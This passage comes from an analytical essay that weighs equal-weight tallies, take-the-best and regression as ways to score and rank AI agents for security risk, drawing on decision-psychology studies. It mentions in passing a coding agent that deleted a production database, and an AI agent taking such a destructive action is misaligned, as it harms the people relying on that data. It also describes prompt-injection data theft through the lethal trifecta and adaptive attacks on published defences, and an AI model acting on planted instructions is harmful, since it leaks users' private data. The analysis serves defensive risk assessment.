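Gigerenzer and Brighton, in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), point out a slight imbalance in these early studies, which cross-validated regression but not the tally. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein corrected this in a 1999 contest on 20 datasets, described in *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008). The datasets had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues, or properties. The outcomes included house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates.

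Each task was to pick which of two objects had the higher value, so guessing would be right half the time. One dataset covered homelessness in 50 US cities. Four of them appear below, with each cue coded so that 1 suggests more homelessness.

| Cue, from most to least valid | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Low vacancy rate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
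| High temperature | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Tally** | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| **Homeless people per million** | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |

The tally is right for five of the six possible pairs and wrong for Chicago and New York. Take-the-best checks the cues in order of validity and bases its prediction on the first one that differs between the two cities. It also gets Chicago and New York wrong, because New York has rent control and Chicago doesn't.

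Czerlinski and colleagues split each dataset in half at random, fitted every method to one half and tested it on the other, and repeated this 1,000 times. Regression fitted the first half best. On the second half it did worse than both simple rules, as long as all the methods used yes/no cues. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* (2010), list the average accuracy on the second half:

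| Method | Yes/no cues | Original amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Cues in random order, deciding on the first that separates the pair | 65% | – |
| Regression | 68% | 76% |
| Tally | 69% | – |
| Take-the-best | 71% | 76% |
| Naive Bayes, which combines the cues' validities as if the cues were independent | 73% | – |

The tally beats regression by one percentage point when both use yes/no answers, but regression beats the tally by seven points when it can use the original amounts. In this comparison, turning amounts into yes/no answers reduced accuracy far more than ignoring the weights did. A company that knows how many customer records an agent can reach may lose more accuracy by recording only "yes" than by giving that answer the same weight as the others.

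### Very small samples

Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated the comparison on 19 of the datasets, using only two to ten objects for fitting. With two objects, the tally was the most accurate of nine methods. Regression needed nine objects to beat it, even when it used the original amounts. Take-the-best with original amounts was the most accurate method from three objects upwards. With seven, it was right 74% of the time, close to its maximum of 76%.

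These rules need so little data because they depend mainly on each cue's direction, meaning whether it points to a higher or lower outcome. Two objects were enough to get a cue's direction right about 60% of the time, and ten objects about 80%. Take-the-best's accuracy depended heavily on how many directions were correct and much less on whether the cues were in the right order.

Şimşek and Buckmann, in *Learning From Small Samples* (2015), calculate how fast this learning goes. Suppose a cue points the right way in 80% of comparisons. After a single past comparison, a researcher will infer its direction correctly with probability .80. The chance of deciding the next case correctly is then

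.80 × .80 + .20 × .20 = .68,

which is 85% of the best possible accuracy for that cue. After three comparisons it is about .74.

Şimşek and Buckmann also tested the methods on 63 datasets. The tally generally did best when there were very few past comparisons. With plenty of data, fitted weights predicted slightly better. When they fitted every method to half of the objects, the tally came last, with an average accuracy of 72.5% against 74.7% for logistic regression, a version of regression for yes/no outcomes.

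### Bias and variance

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results by splitting a method's average squared error into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the truth and the method's prediction averaged over all the samples a researcher might have drawn. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict.

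In an invented example, agents that can reach private data but have no other listed property have an average risk of 6 points. The tally gives every property 5 points, so its bias is 1. It has no variance, because past cases don't affect its weights. Regression has no bias, because its estimates average 6, but with 20 past agents they typically miss by 3 points in either direction, a variance of 9. Doubling the number of past agents would halve that variance. Noise is 4 for both methods.

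| Method | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tally | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Regression on 20 agents | 0 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Regression on 180 agents | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Regression on 720 agents | 0 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |

The tally always has a small error, while regression on a small sample is right on average but far off in most individual samples. The two methods are equally accurate at 180 agents. If the true figure were 15 points instead of 6, the tally's squared bias would be 100, and regression would be more accurate even with 20 agents. A tally therefore works best when the properties differ only moderately in importance.

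More flexible methods have the same problem. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves of increasing complexity to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London. More complex curves matched the 30 days better, but a fairly simple curve predicted the remaining days best. This was because the complex curves also followed accidental ups and downs in the sample, which statisticians call overfitting.

### The flat maximum

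The tally's bias is often small because many different sets of weights produce nearly the same scores. Accuracy therefore stays near its peak across a wide range of weights, a pattern called the flat maximum, and equal weights often fall within that range.

Suppose two reviewers score agents on two uncorrelated properties, X and Y, measured on the same scale. One reviewer counts X double (2X + Y) and the other counts Y double (X + 2Y). Dawes gives the correlation between their scores as .80. An equal-weight score, X + Y, correlates .95 with each.

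Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested the idea with random weights. They generated 10,000 sets of weights for each study, fixing only the direction of each predictor. In the Oregon study, the random weights had an average correlation of .39 with the faculty ratings, about the same as cross-validated regression. Equal weights must do better than the average random set, because averaging many imperfect scores cancels some of their errors.

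Different weights don't always produce similar scores. Counting a property in the wrong direction can make predictions much worse, since X + Y and X − Y don't correlate at all when the two properties are uncorrelated and equally variable. Weights also matter more when properties are negatively correlated. If X and Y correlate at −.5, the two reviewers' scores correlate at only .50. This could affect agents, because a company that follows the Rule of Two removes one property whenever the other two are present. The three properties will then tend to correlate negatively among its unsupervised agents, and the choice of weights will matter more than it did in most of the psychologists' examples.

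### Dawes's two conditions

Dawes argues that linear rules, with fitted or equal weights, succeed because people are good at choosing predictors but poor at combining them. An expert should therefore pick the predictors, and a formula should add them up. He cites a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, in which expert doctors recorded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. Their severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded predicted survival.

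This division of labour works only if the predictors are well chosen and each has a conditionally monotone relationship with the outcome, meaning that higher values of the predictor always predict a higher outcome, or always a lower one, whatever the values of the other predictors.

#### Well-chosen predictors

Corrigan and Dawes summarised their advice as "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". The adding is easy because of the flat maximum, which means that many choices of weights predict about equally well. But no choice of weights can make up for a missing predictor. AIVSS's tally, for example, leaves out whether outsiders can write what the agent reads.

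A few good predictors can be enough. In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) studied 165,000 court cases in which judges decided whether to release a defendant without bail before trial. They built a points scheme from only the defendant's age and number of previous failures to appear in court. It predicted almost exactly as well as a random forest (a flexible machine-learning method) with 64 features. They estimated that courts using the scheme could release 84% of defendants without bail instead of 69%, while the share who failed to appear would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%.

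Jung and colleagues didn't give every item equal points, however. They calculated the points by regression on past cases and rounded them to whole numbers. They also knew from outcome data that age and past failures to appear were strong predictors. The study is good evidence for short lists and coarse weights, but it doesn't show that experts can choose the right items without outcome data.

#### Conditionally monotone relationships

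A property is conditionally monotone if having it never lowers the risk, whatever values the other properties take, though the amount it adds can vary. In an experiment that Dawes reports, researchers assigned each ellipse a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for size, elongation and greyness. Every term in the formula is a product, yet an equal-weight sum of the three dimensions correlated .97 with the true values, because a higher value on any dimension always raised the result. A tally can be less accurate when yes/no properties are dangerous only in combination.

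Long-term memory might break this condition in agents. It could lower the risk from an agent that works only with vetted material, by helping it avoid repeating mistakes, but raise the risk from an agent that reads strangers' emails, because planted instructions could be stored there. A tally has to count memory as either raising or lowering risk for both agents.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues asked 50 students in Berlin whether each of 51 cues, from ten of the datasets, would go with a higher or lower outcome. The students were right 67% of the time. The researchers then ran a tally using the direction most students chose for each cue. In seven datasets, this tally was right in 68% of comparisons, slightly better than a tally that had learned the directions from half of the data. In the other three, it was right in only 41%, worse than guessing. The researchers formed these two groups after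 seeing which directions the students had misjudged, so the results illustrate the danger but don't measure how common it is.

In one of the three misleading datasets, on highway accidents, the students expected roads with higher speed limits to have more accidents, but roads with lower limits had more. This is perhaps because authorities set lower limits on roads that are already dangerous. Incident records for agents could mislead in a similar way. If a company supervises its most powerful agents closely, they may have fewer incidents than its weaker ones, and a regression on those records would predict lower risk for more powerful agents.

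### Stronger rivals and better starting points

Regression may have been too weak a benchmark for simple rules. Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, compared the simple rule take-the-best with a neural network, a decision-tree program and two methods that judge a new case by its similarity to past ones. Each method had to judge which of two German cities was larger. Take-the-best did better than the others with few training examples and almost as well with many. Since all the methods performed similarly, Chater and colleagues saw no strong reason to prefer take-the-best as a model of human thinking.

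Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that the test included the comparisons used for training, which favours methods that overfit. When Brighton repeated it on separate cases, take-the-best was more accurate than its rivals at every sample size, a result he found typical of the 20 datasets. This supports take-the-best more than it supports the tally. In Şimşek and Buckmann's larger study, a decision-tree method also became more accurate than the tally once it had half of the objects to learn from.

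A more serious objection concerns the claim that ignoring information can improve predictions. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, argue that using all the information is always better, provided that it's combined with suitable prior beliefs. In Bayesian statistics, a prior describes what someone believes before seeing the data. Their method extends ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

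Σ(outcome − prediction)² + θ Σw².

The second term acts like a prior belief that the weights are close to zero, and θ is the strength of that belief. Parpart and colleagues keep this prior but fix the sign of every weight in advance. They then average over all sets of weights with those signs, counting a set more the better it fits both the data and the prior, rather than picking the single set that minimises the sum. With a very weak prior, the result is close to ordinary regression, except that no weight can have the wrong sign. As the prior gets stronger, the averaged weights shrink towards zero and their ratios approach 1. Only the ratios matter when comparing two objects, so an infinitely strong prior produces a tally.

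Parpart and colleagues ran this method on the 20 datasets from the contest. An intermediate prior gave the best predictions on every dataset and at every sample size they tried. Ordinary regression also beat the tally when both started with the correct directions. Much of the tally's advantage in the original contest therefore came from regression's errors about direction in small samples.

This is a good argument against keeping equal weights once outcome data exist. Before then, this method has only its prior, which treats all the properties alike, so its expected weights are equal and a tally is the sensible starting point.

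*Robust Priors for Regularized Regression* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love, 2021) develops a practical version of this idea. It replaces ridge regression's penalty on Σw² with one on the distance between each weight and the tally's weight, so a strong penalty pulls the result towards the tally instead of towards zero. Predictions on the 20 datasets stayed accurate whether the penalty was weak or strong. Early researchers on psychological testing already shrank regression weights towards their average, according to *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019). A company could do the same with its checklist. If the tally gives a property 5 points and a handful of incidents suggests 9, the company might use 6 for now and move closer to 9 as more incidents confirm the difference.

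All these tests drew the training and test cases from the same dataset. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, warn that research on equal weights doesn't by itself show that simple rules do better when conditions change. They prove that a linear rule predicts better than a flexible model in a new setting if less than half of the nonlinear pattern from the old setting carries over. Suppose a flexible model has learned that a pair of properties adds 4 points of risk beyond their separate effects. If the true figure in the new setting is 1, using the old pattern gives an error of 3 and ignoring it gives an error of 1. If the true figure is 3, the errors are reversed. A tally can still go wrong if a single property's effect changes. For example, if a vendor makes its model much better at resisting planted instructions, reading outsiders'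 text should add fewer points.

### What carries over to agents

The strongest argument for tallying agent properties is that outcome data is scarce. By Dawes's rule of thumb, a company would need 150 to 200 agents with known outcomes to fit weights for AIVSS's ten properties, and 180 to 240 for ARC's twelve ratings. Even that may be too few when harm is rare. At a base rate of 2%, 200 agents would include about four harmful ones, which is very little data for estimating ten weights. This makes OWASP's use of equal weights easier to defend than it first appears.

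Dawes also recommends equal weights where nobody can measure the outcome. His example is a 1970s dispute in Denver over which bullet the police should use. Policymakers cared about stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders, but couldn't agree on how much each mattered. Two researchers had ballistics experts rate the bullets on each dimension, then weighted the three equally. The city accepted the resulting choice, which the experts had rated more effective and less dangerous than the bullet then in use. The tally produced an agreement, but nobody tested its predictions against later shootings. A tally of agent properties can likewise settle an argument within a company without being accurate.

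The evidence for equal weighting doesn't show that a checklist includes the right properties. Dawes's predictors were test scores and grades, which he could check against later results. Nobody has checked the items on agent checklists, or the directions assigned to them, in this way. If several items are irrelevant or scored in the wrong direction, equal weighting won't correct the error.

Approving an agent also differs from ranking several. In the 20-dataset contest, the methods predicted which of two objects ranked higher, and Dawes defended the correlation coefficient by arguing that most social choices involve picking the best from a group. A company deciding whether an agent may run unsupervised judges it against a fixed standard. A tally could rank agents well and still have a cut-off that lets most of the dangerous ones through. The psychological evidence therefore supports using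 a tally to decide which agents the security team should examine first more than it supports using one to approve them.

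## Which kinds of environment favour a tally, and which favour one decisive property?

When a security team is choosing which of two agents to examine first, a tally picks the agent with more properties. Take-the-best uses the first property on which the agents differ and ignores any after it. It was slightly more accurate than the tally on average in the contest on 20 datasets, but a company can't infer from that average which rule suits its own agents. Psychologists have studied when each rule works better, using mathematical proofs, simulations and data on things such as cities and golfers.

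### How take-the-best reaches a decision

Take-the-best needs the properties in order of validity, which is how often a property points the right way when it separates two cases. Gigerenzer and colleagues define validity as

v = R ÷ (R + W),

where R is the number of right predictions from that property alone and W is the number of wrong ones. Suppose a company looks back at its agents and finds 40 pairs in which only one agent could reach private data. If that agent caused more harm in 30 of the pairs, the validity is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. Pairs in which both agents or neither had the property don't count.

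To compare two agents, the reviewer follows three steps:

1. Look up the most valid property that remains.
2. If only one of the agents has it, stop. Otherwise return to step 1.
3. Predict that the agent with the property is riskier.

If the reviewer checks every property without reaching a decision, they guess. The original rule has an earlier step for objects the person has never heard of, but a company with a full inventory of its agents doesn't need that step.

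Ordering questions by validity ignores overlap between them. If almost every agent that can send email can also reach private data, the second question adds little after the first, but the two may still be asked back to back. Gigerenzer and colleagues tested whether another order would do better, using nine cues about 83 German cities. They searched all possible orders for the one that best fitted half of the cities. That order predicted the other half less well than the order by validity, because it had overfitted the first half.

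### When one property outweighs the rest

The weights of the ignored properties determine whether they could have changed the answer. An environment is non-compensatory when each property outweighs all the less important ones together, as with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. In 2002, Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved that take-the-best makes the same choices as a linear rule with such weights, provided the properties are yes/no and both rules rank them in the same order. The choices match because, if the first property that separates two agents is worth 8 points, the remaining ones can give the other agent at most 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. No linear rule can therefore beat take-the-best in such an environment.

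Two of the invented agents from the first section show what this means. The room-booking agent has only one property, since it changes records without approval. The inbox assistant that only drafts replies has three others. Suppose the true risk of an agent is the sum of the weights of its properties:

| Property | Room-booking agent | Drafting assistant | Non-compensatory weight | Near-equal weight |
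|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without approval | Yes | No | 8 | 11 |
| Reaches private data | No | Yes | 4 | 9 |
| Reads outsiders' text | No | Yes | 2 | 8 |
| Keeps a memory | No | Yes | 1 | 7 |

With the non-compensatory weights, the room-booking agent is riskier by 8 points to 7. With the near-equal weights, the drafting assistant is riskier by 24 to 11. Take-the-best stops at the first property and rates the room-booking agent as riskier in both cases, so it is right only with the first set of weights. The tally rates the drafting assistant as riskier both times, by three properties to one, so it is right only with the second set.

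As an informal test, a company can ask its own experts which of the same pair is riskier. If they choose the drafting assistant, they don't believe that acting without approval outweighs the other three properties together.

### Short lists and long lists

Near-equal weights don't guarantee that the tally does better across many agents. Suppose a company has 16 agents, one for each possible combination of answers to the four questions. The table shows how many of the 120 possible pairs each rule ranks correctly, counting a guess as half right.

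| Rule | Weights 8, 4, 2, 1 | Weights 11, 9, 8, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 120 | 111 |
| Tally, guessing when tied | 97.5 | 106.5 |
| Tally, with take-the-best to break ties | 111 | 120 |

In 27 of the pairs, both agents have the same number of properties, so the tally has to guess. Take-the-best never has to guess here and is more accurate than the plain tally, even with the near-equal weights. With those weights, the tally is more accurate than take-the-best only when take-the-best is used to break its ties.

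Martignon and Hoffrage call information scarce when the number of properties is no more than log₂ N, where N is the number of objects. The 16 agents are an example, because log₂ 16 = 4. When information is scarce and there are fewer than 1,000 objects, take-the-best is more accurate than a tally in most environments. A tally's main strength is that it lets several weaker properties outweigh a stronger one, and a short list offers few chances for that. Martignon and Hoffrage established the result about take-the-best by exhaustive counting, so "most" means most possible environments, which may differ from those that companies face.

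By this definition, information from the five questions is scarce once the company has 32 agents. With three yes/no questions, like Meta's, it is scarce once there are eight agents. With ten questions, it would become scarce only at 1,024 agents, which is beyond the range of the result.

If a checklist has fewer than log₂ N yes/no questions for N agents, some agents must have identical answers, and no rule based on those answers can distinguish between them. With five questions, a company with 1,000 agents has an average of 31 agents for each possible set of answers.

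Long lists help the tally more. Martignon and Hoffrage proved that a tally ranks every object correctly if the list contains every possible uncertain cue, meaning every cue that is useful but sometimes wrong. Five agents are enough to illustrate this. Suppose A is the riskiest and E the safest. There are exactly eight ways to give a yes/no property to some of them so that it points the right way in more than half of the comparisons it separates, but not in all of them:

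| Property | A | B | C | D | E | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| **Tally** | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | |

The tally ranks all five agents correctly, although every property is sometimes wrong. Take-the-best starts with property 1 and wrongly ranks C above B.

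No real checklist is this complete. The tally succeeds here because different properties give wrong answers on different pairs, so the errors cancel out. Ten questions about slightly different kinds of email access would mostly give wrong answers on the same pairs, so adding them up would help much less.

### How often the rules disagree in real data

In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek looked for these structures in 51 datasets from fields such as medicine, business and sport. Strictly non-compensatory weights were uncommon. After converting amounts to yes/no values, Şimşek fitted many linear rules to each dataset, and in 32 of the datasets fewer than 1% of the rules had such weights. Even so, in the median dataset, the first property that separated two objects favoured the same object as the full linear rule in 96% of pairs with yes/no values and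 85% with the original amounts.

The agreement is so high partly because one object often dominates another, meaning it has every property the other has and at least one more. For example, the inbox assistant that sends its own replies has all the properties of the coding agent and also reads outsiders' text, so a tally, take-the-best and any linear rule with positive weights all rank it higher. In the median dataset, one object dominated the other or the two had identical values in 54% of pairs.

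A looser form, cumulative dominance, also requires knowing the properties' order of importance. Suppose one agent has the first and third most important properties and another has the second and fourth. Going down the list, the first agent's running totals are 1, 1, 2, 2 and the second's are 0, 1, 1, 2. The first agent is never behind, so it is riskier under any positive weights that decrease down the list. Take-the-best ranks it higher, while the tally gives a tie. The median share of pairs with cumulative dominance was 89%, including identical pairs. In a typical dataset of this kind, the two rules can therefore contradict each other in only about one pair in ten.

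### Spread, correlation and noise

Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *Regions of rationality*, mapped the conditions that suit each rule. They simulated 20 environments with three or five cues, varying the amount of noise and how strongly the cues correlated with one another. They drew 40 objects, fitted the rules to half and tested them on the other half, and repeated this 5,000 times. One task was to pick the best of three objects, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

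The table shows the percentage of correct choices in the noisiest and least noisy versions of each setting. For yes/no cues, it compares a version of take-the-best for three options with a tally that uses that version to break ties.

| Cues | Average correlation among cues | Strongest cue alone, amounts | Equal weights, amounts | Take-the-best, yes/no | Tally with tie-break, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
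| 3 | 0.0 | 50 to 71 | 52 to 64 | 50 to 63 | 50 to 62 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 51 to 70 | 45 to 52 | 46 to 55 | 46 to 53 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 47 to 62 | 52 to 74 | 48 to 66 | 50 to 68 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 46 to 70 | 47 to 53 | 45 to 57 | 47 to 54 |

Noise makes every rule less accurate and shrinks the differences in accuracy between rules, because even the better rule can predict little when much of the outcome is unpredictable.

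Correlation among cues hurts equal weighting, and a formula from Hogarth and Karelaia's appendix explains why. They measure a cue's strength by its correlation with the outcome, which differs from validity as defined above. If k cues have an average strength s and correlate with one another at c on average, their equal-weight sum has a strength of

s ÷ √[(1 + (k − 1)c) ÷ k].

In the least noisy settings with five cues, the average strength of a cue was about 0.4. When the cues correlate at 0.1, the formula gives their sum a strength of 0.76, so adding them up was better than using the strongest single cue, which had a strength of 0.6. When the correlation is 0.6, the sum's strength is only 0.49, and the strongest cue was better, with a strength of 0.8. With an average strength of 0.4 and a strongest cue of 0.6, the sum would be better as long as the correlation stayed below about 0.3.

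A wide spread of strengths helps a single-cue rule when one cue is very strong. Wang and colleagues also conclude from several studies that take-the-best does relatively better when cues differ widely in quality and when they overlap. Hogarth and Karelaia found that spread alone had less effect than they expected. In their analysis of the simulations, it did not help predict the accuracy of most rules once they accounted for factors such as the strength of the best cue and of the cues' average.

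Hogarth and Karelaia say the choice of rule can be important when cues are weakly correlated. When cues correlate strongly, an object with one of them usually has the others too, so different rules tend to select the same object. Five of the rules agreed with one another in 66% of choices when the cues were correlated, but in only 57% with five weakly correlated cues. But the widest gaps in the table, 18 and 17 points, come from the two settings with strongly correlated cues, because one cue in each was much stronger than the rest.

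The differences are much smaller for yes/no checklists. Take-the-best and the tally with a tie-break were within four percentage points of each other in all 20 environments. Breaking ties at random could lower accuracy by more than that. In the least noisy setting with three uncorrelated cues, it reduced the tally's accuracy from 62% to 55%. The single-cue rules had some help because Hogarth and Karelaia specified which cues were strongest instead of estimating this from data, though later simulations suggested that this made little difference.

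Real data gave similar results. In picking the highest-ranked of three golfers, a single cue was right 72% of the time and equal weights 68%. Equal weights did better for economics PhD programmes (83% to 75%), where the cues were about equally strong, and for digital cameras (72% to 66%), where the cues were only weakly correlated.

### From choosing between agents to judging one

Most of this evidence concerns choosing between options, but a company that reviews agents as they arrive must decide whether to flag each one on its own. Wang and colleagues say that researchers know less about which environments suit rules for this kind of task. They speculate that non-compensatory weights and overlapping cues matter there too.

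The result on non-compensatory weights carries over to cut-offs, because comparing an agent's score with a cut-off is like comparing it with the score of an imaginary second agent. Suppose the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1 and the company flags any agent with at least 6 points. An agent that acts without approval already has 8, so the reviewer can flag it and stop. If it doesn't, and it can't reach private data either, it has at most 3 points and passes. If it can reach private data, the reviewer asks the third question, whether it also reads outsiders' text, and flags it if it does, since it then has at least 6 points; otherwise it has at most 5 and passes. The reviewer never needs the fourth question, and the first three form a fast-and-frugal tree that always gives the same verdict as the weighted sum.

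Dominance also applies to agent risk. If a company has refused an agent, it should be at least as wary of another that has the same properties plus one more, provided the extra property never lowers the risk. This comparison requires no weights or incident data.

Take-the-best's advantage when information is scarce is harder to transfer. It comes partly from avoiding ties between pairs of agents, and such ties don't matter when the company only asks whether each agent reaches the cut-off. The percentages in Hogarth and Karelaia's tables also don't translate into sensitivity or specificity. They apply more directly when a security team is choosing the next agent from a queue.

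### Diagnosing the agent-risk environment

Incident records are the natural source for the order of properties, but a few incidents are a poor guide. Suppose four of a company's 200 agents have caused harm, and half of the 196 harmless ones can reach private data. If three of the four harmful agents can reach it too, the property correctly separates 294 pairs of one harmful and one harmless agent and gets 98 wrong, a validity of 0.75. If only two of them can, the validity falls to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Because a single agent can change the order this much, small samples favour a tally, which needs only the direction of each property. Take-the-best could still work, since in the earlier tests on very small samples its accuracy depended more on directions than on order. But those tests had a measured outcome for every object, whereas most agents have no incident to learn from.

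Companies can also learn from logs of what their agents do, but these have gaps. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined how useful such logs are for judging a planned change to an agent, in this case adding a gate that refuses risky actions and lets the agent try something else. A log of 7,200 episodes was not enough to decide whether to adopt either of two such gates, because it contained no refusals and so no record of what the agent would do after one. Rerunning only the episodes a gate would block, from saved states, led to the same decisions as a live test. A company could run similar targeted tests to learn how much a property matters, instead of waiting for more incidents.

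Correlation among properties is easier to measure, since it requires only an inventory of agents and their checklist answers. Agents built from the same template may share most of their properties, which would favour one strong property over a tally. The Rule of Two instead makes the properties less likely to occur together. If every unsupervised agent has exactly two of Meta's three properties, the tally can't rank them. To separate them, the company would need to know which property matters most, or add questions.

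The checklists now in use don't establish whether one property dominates. The rules in AIVSS and ARC were chosen without outcome data. Şimşek's results suggest that a company shouldn't assume non-compensatory weights, since they were rare even in datasets where researchers could estimate them. If properties are dangerous only in combination, no fixed set of weights will describe the risk accurately.

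Agent incidents are probably noisy, because whether a vulnerable agent comes to harm depends on whether someone attacks it, and the agent's own behaviour varies too. Zhao and colleagues note that even the way a server batches requests can change a model's output. A checklist doesn't show how noisy outcomes are, but a company can estimate part of the noise by running the same test many times. The noisier the outcomes, the less it matters which sensible rule the company picks, and the stronger the case for the rule reviewers find easiest to apply.

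Agents also change more often than German cities do. Zhao and colleagues show that old logs describe a changed agent only if everything outside the planned change stays the same and the agent doesn't behave differently in anticipation of it. A supplier breaks the first condition when it updates a tool or replaces the model behind an unchanged name. Repairs after an incident can break it too. Zhao and colleagues mention a 2025 case in which a provider separated its development and production databases only after a coding agent had deleted production data, so the incident is weak evidence of the repaired system's risk.

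Resistance to prompt injection is just as hard to treat as a fixed quantity. Researchers defeated most of the 12 published defences mentioned earlier by adapting their attacks, so a figure measured against one set of attacks may not hold for the next. How long an order of properties stays useful depends partly on how quickly models become more capable or more resistant. A company can track both by running the same capability tests, along with newly adapted attacks, on each new model version.

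Instability is a bigger problem for take-the-best than for a tally, because take-the-best relies heavily on the first property. Among the 16 agents above, the first property decides 64 of the 120 comparisons. If it stopped mattering, for instance because a new model reliably ignored planted instructions, take-the-best would do no better than guessing in those comparisons, while the tally would have one useless item out of four. A change that reversed a property's effect on risk would make both rules less accurate.

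The effect of an adversary on the choice is less clear. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued that simple rules fail against competitors who respond to them. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022) answer in *Studies in Ecological Rationality* with a computer tournament of ten strategies for two-player games. One simple strategy treated all the opponent's possible moves as equally likely, much as a tally treats all its items as equally important, and chose the action with the best average payoff. It outperformed the Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's.

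However, the tournament only weakly supports tallying agent properties. The players moved once and at the same time, so nobody could study an opponent's rule before choosing. An attacker, or a team that wants its agent approved, may be able to read the checklist first. A rule that often stops at one property then gives them an obvious target.

For a company with few incidents and no evidence of a dominant property, the most defensible way to rank agents is a tally with ties broken by the property that its experts consider most important. Several features of the environment could change that choice:

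| Feature of the environment | Suits a tally | Suits one decisive property | What is known about agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | Enough to judge directions but not order | Enough to identify a clearly stronger property | Harm may be too rare to order properties reliably; targeted tests can add evidence |
| Number of properties | Many, with mistakes on different agents | No more than log₂ of the number of agents, when ranking | Five yes/no questions are scarce from 32 agents upwards |
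| Correlation among properties | Weak | Strong, with one property much better than the rest | Unknown until a company checks its inventory; the Rule of Two can leave every agent with the same tally |
| Importance of properties | Roughly equal | Each outweighs all the lesser ones together | Unknown; existing checklists set weights by judgement |
| Noise | Either rule, since differences shrink | Either rule, since differences shrink | Probably high; repeated tests can measure part of it |
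| Stability over time | Importance changes but directions stay the same | The leading property keeps its importance | Models, tools and attacks change; the effect on the order of properties is unknown |
| Adversary | Probably safer, since no single answer decides | Risky if people can misreport or disguise the deciding property | Attackers exist; the games tested did not let them study the rule first |

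## What if properties are dangerous only in combination?

A tally counts every property as adding some risk of its own, but data theft through prompt injection requires all three parts of the lethal trifecta: untrusted input, private data and a way to send data out.

Suppose planted text takes control of an agent in 10% of attempts, the hijacked agent finds something worth stealing 90% of the time, and it can then send what it found to the attacker 80% of the time. With these invented figures, the attack succeeds in 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 7.2% of attempts. Blocking the agent's way of sending data out reduces this to zero, but on a checklist that counts the three properties, it only lowers the score from 3 to 2.

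Known attacks on agents fit this pattern. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, concludes that real incidents rarely depend on a single flaw, because attackers combine several. *MCP-38* (2026) lists threats to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In one of its examples, a file reader and a network tool each comply with security policy, but together they can leak a private file, which neither could do alone.

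### Eight combinations of three properties

Suppose that half of a company's agents read untrusted input, half can reach private data and half can act outside the company, and that these properties are independent. Each of the eight possible combinations then describes an eighth of the agents, and only the combination of all three properties allows data theft.

| Untrusted input | Private data | Outward action | Tally | Theft possible | "Two or more" | "All three" |
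|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0 | No | pass | pass |
| Yes | No | No | 1 | No | pass | pass |
| No | Yes | No | 1 | No | pass | pass |
| No | No | Yes | 1 | No | pass | pass |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2 | No | flag | pass |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2 | No | flag | pass |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2 | No | flag | pass |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | Yes | flag | flag |

A rule that flags agents with two or more of the properties flags half of all agents, but only a quarter of those are dangerous. A rule that flags only agents with all three makes no errors. If each property were present in only a fifth of agents, just 8% of the agents flagged by the first rule would be dangerous.

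A tally of these three items with a cut-off of 3 is the same as the all-of rule, so it is harmless on a list this short, but it can mislead on a longer one. Suppose the company adds seven items that have nothing to do with data theft, each present in half of its agents. An agent with only the three critical properties scores 3 out of 10. Agents with none of the critical properties score between 0 and 7, and half of them score 4 or more. An attacker can steal data from the first agent but not from any of the others, yet the tally ranks the first agent as less risky than half of them.

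No cut-off solves this problem. To catch every dangerous agent, the company would have to flag all agents with 3 or more points, which is 95% of them. About 13% of the flagged agents would be dangerous, barely more than the 12.5% of all agents. The ten-item tally correlates .36 with danger, slightly less than any one of the critical properties alone (.38). Equal weights worked much better for Dawes's ellipses because their properties varied by degrees and each usually made some difference.

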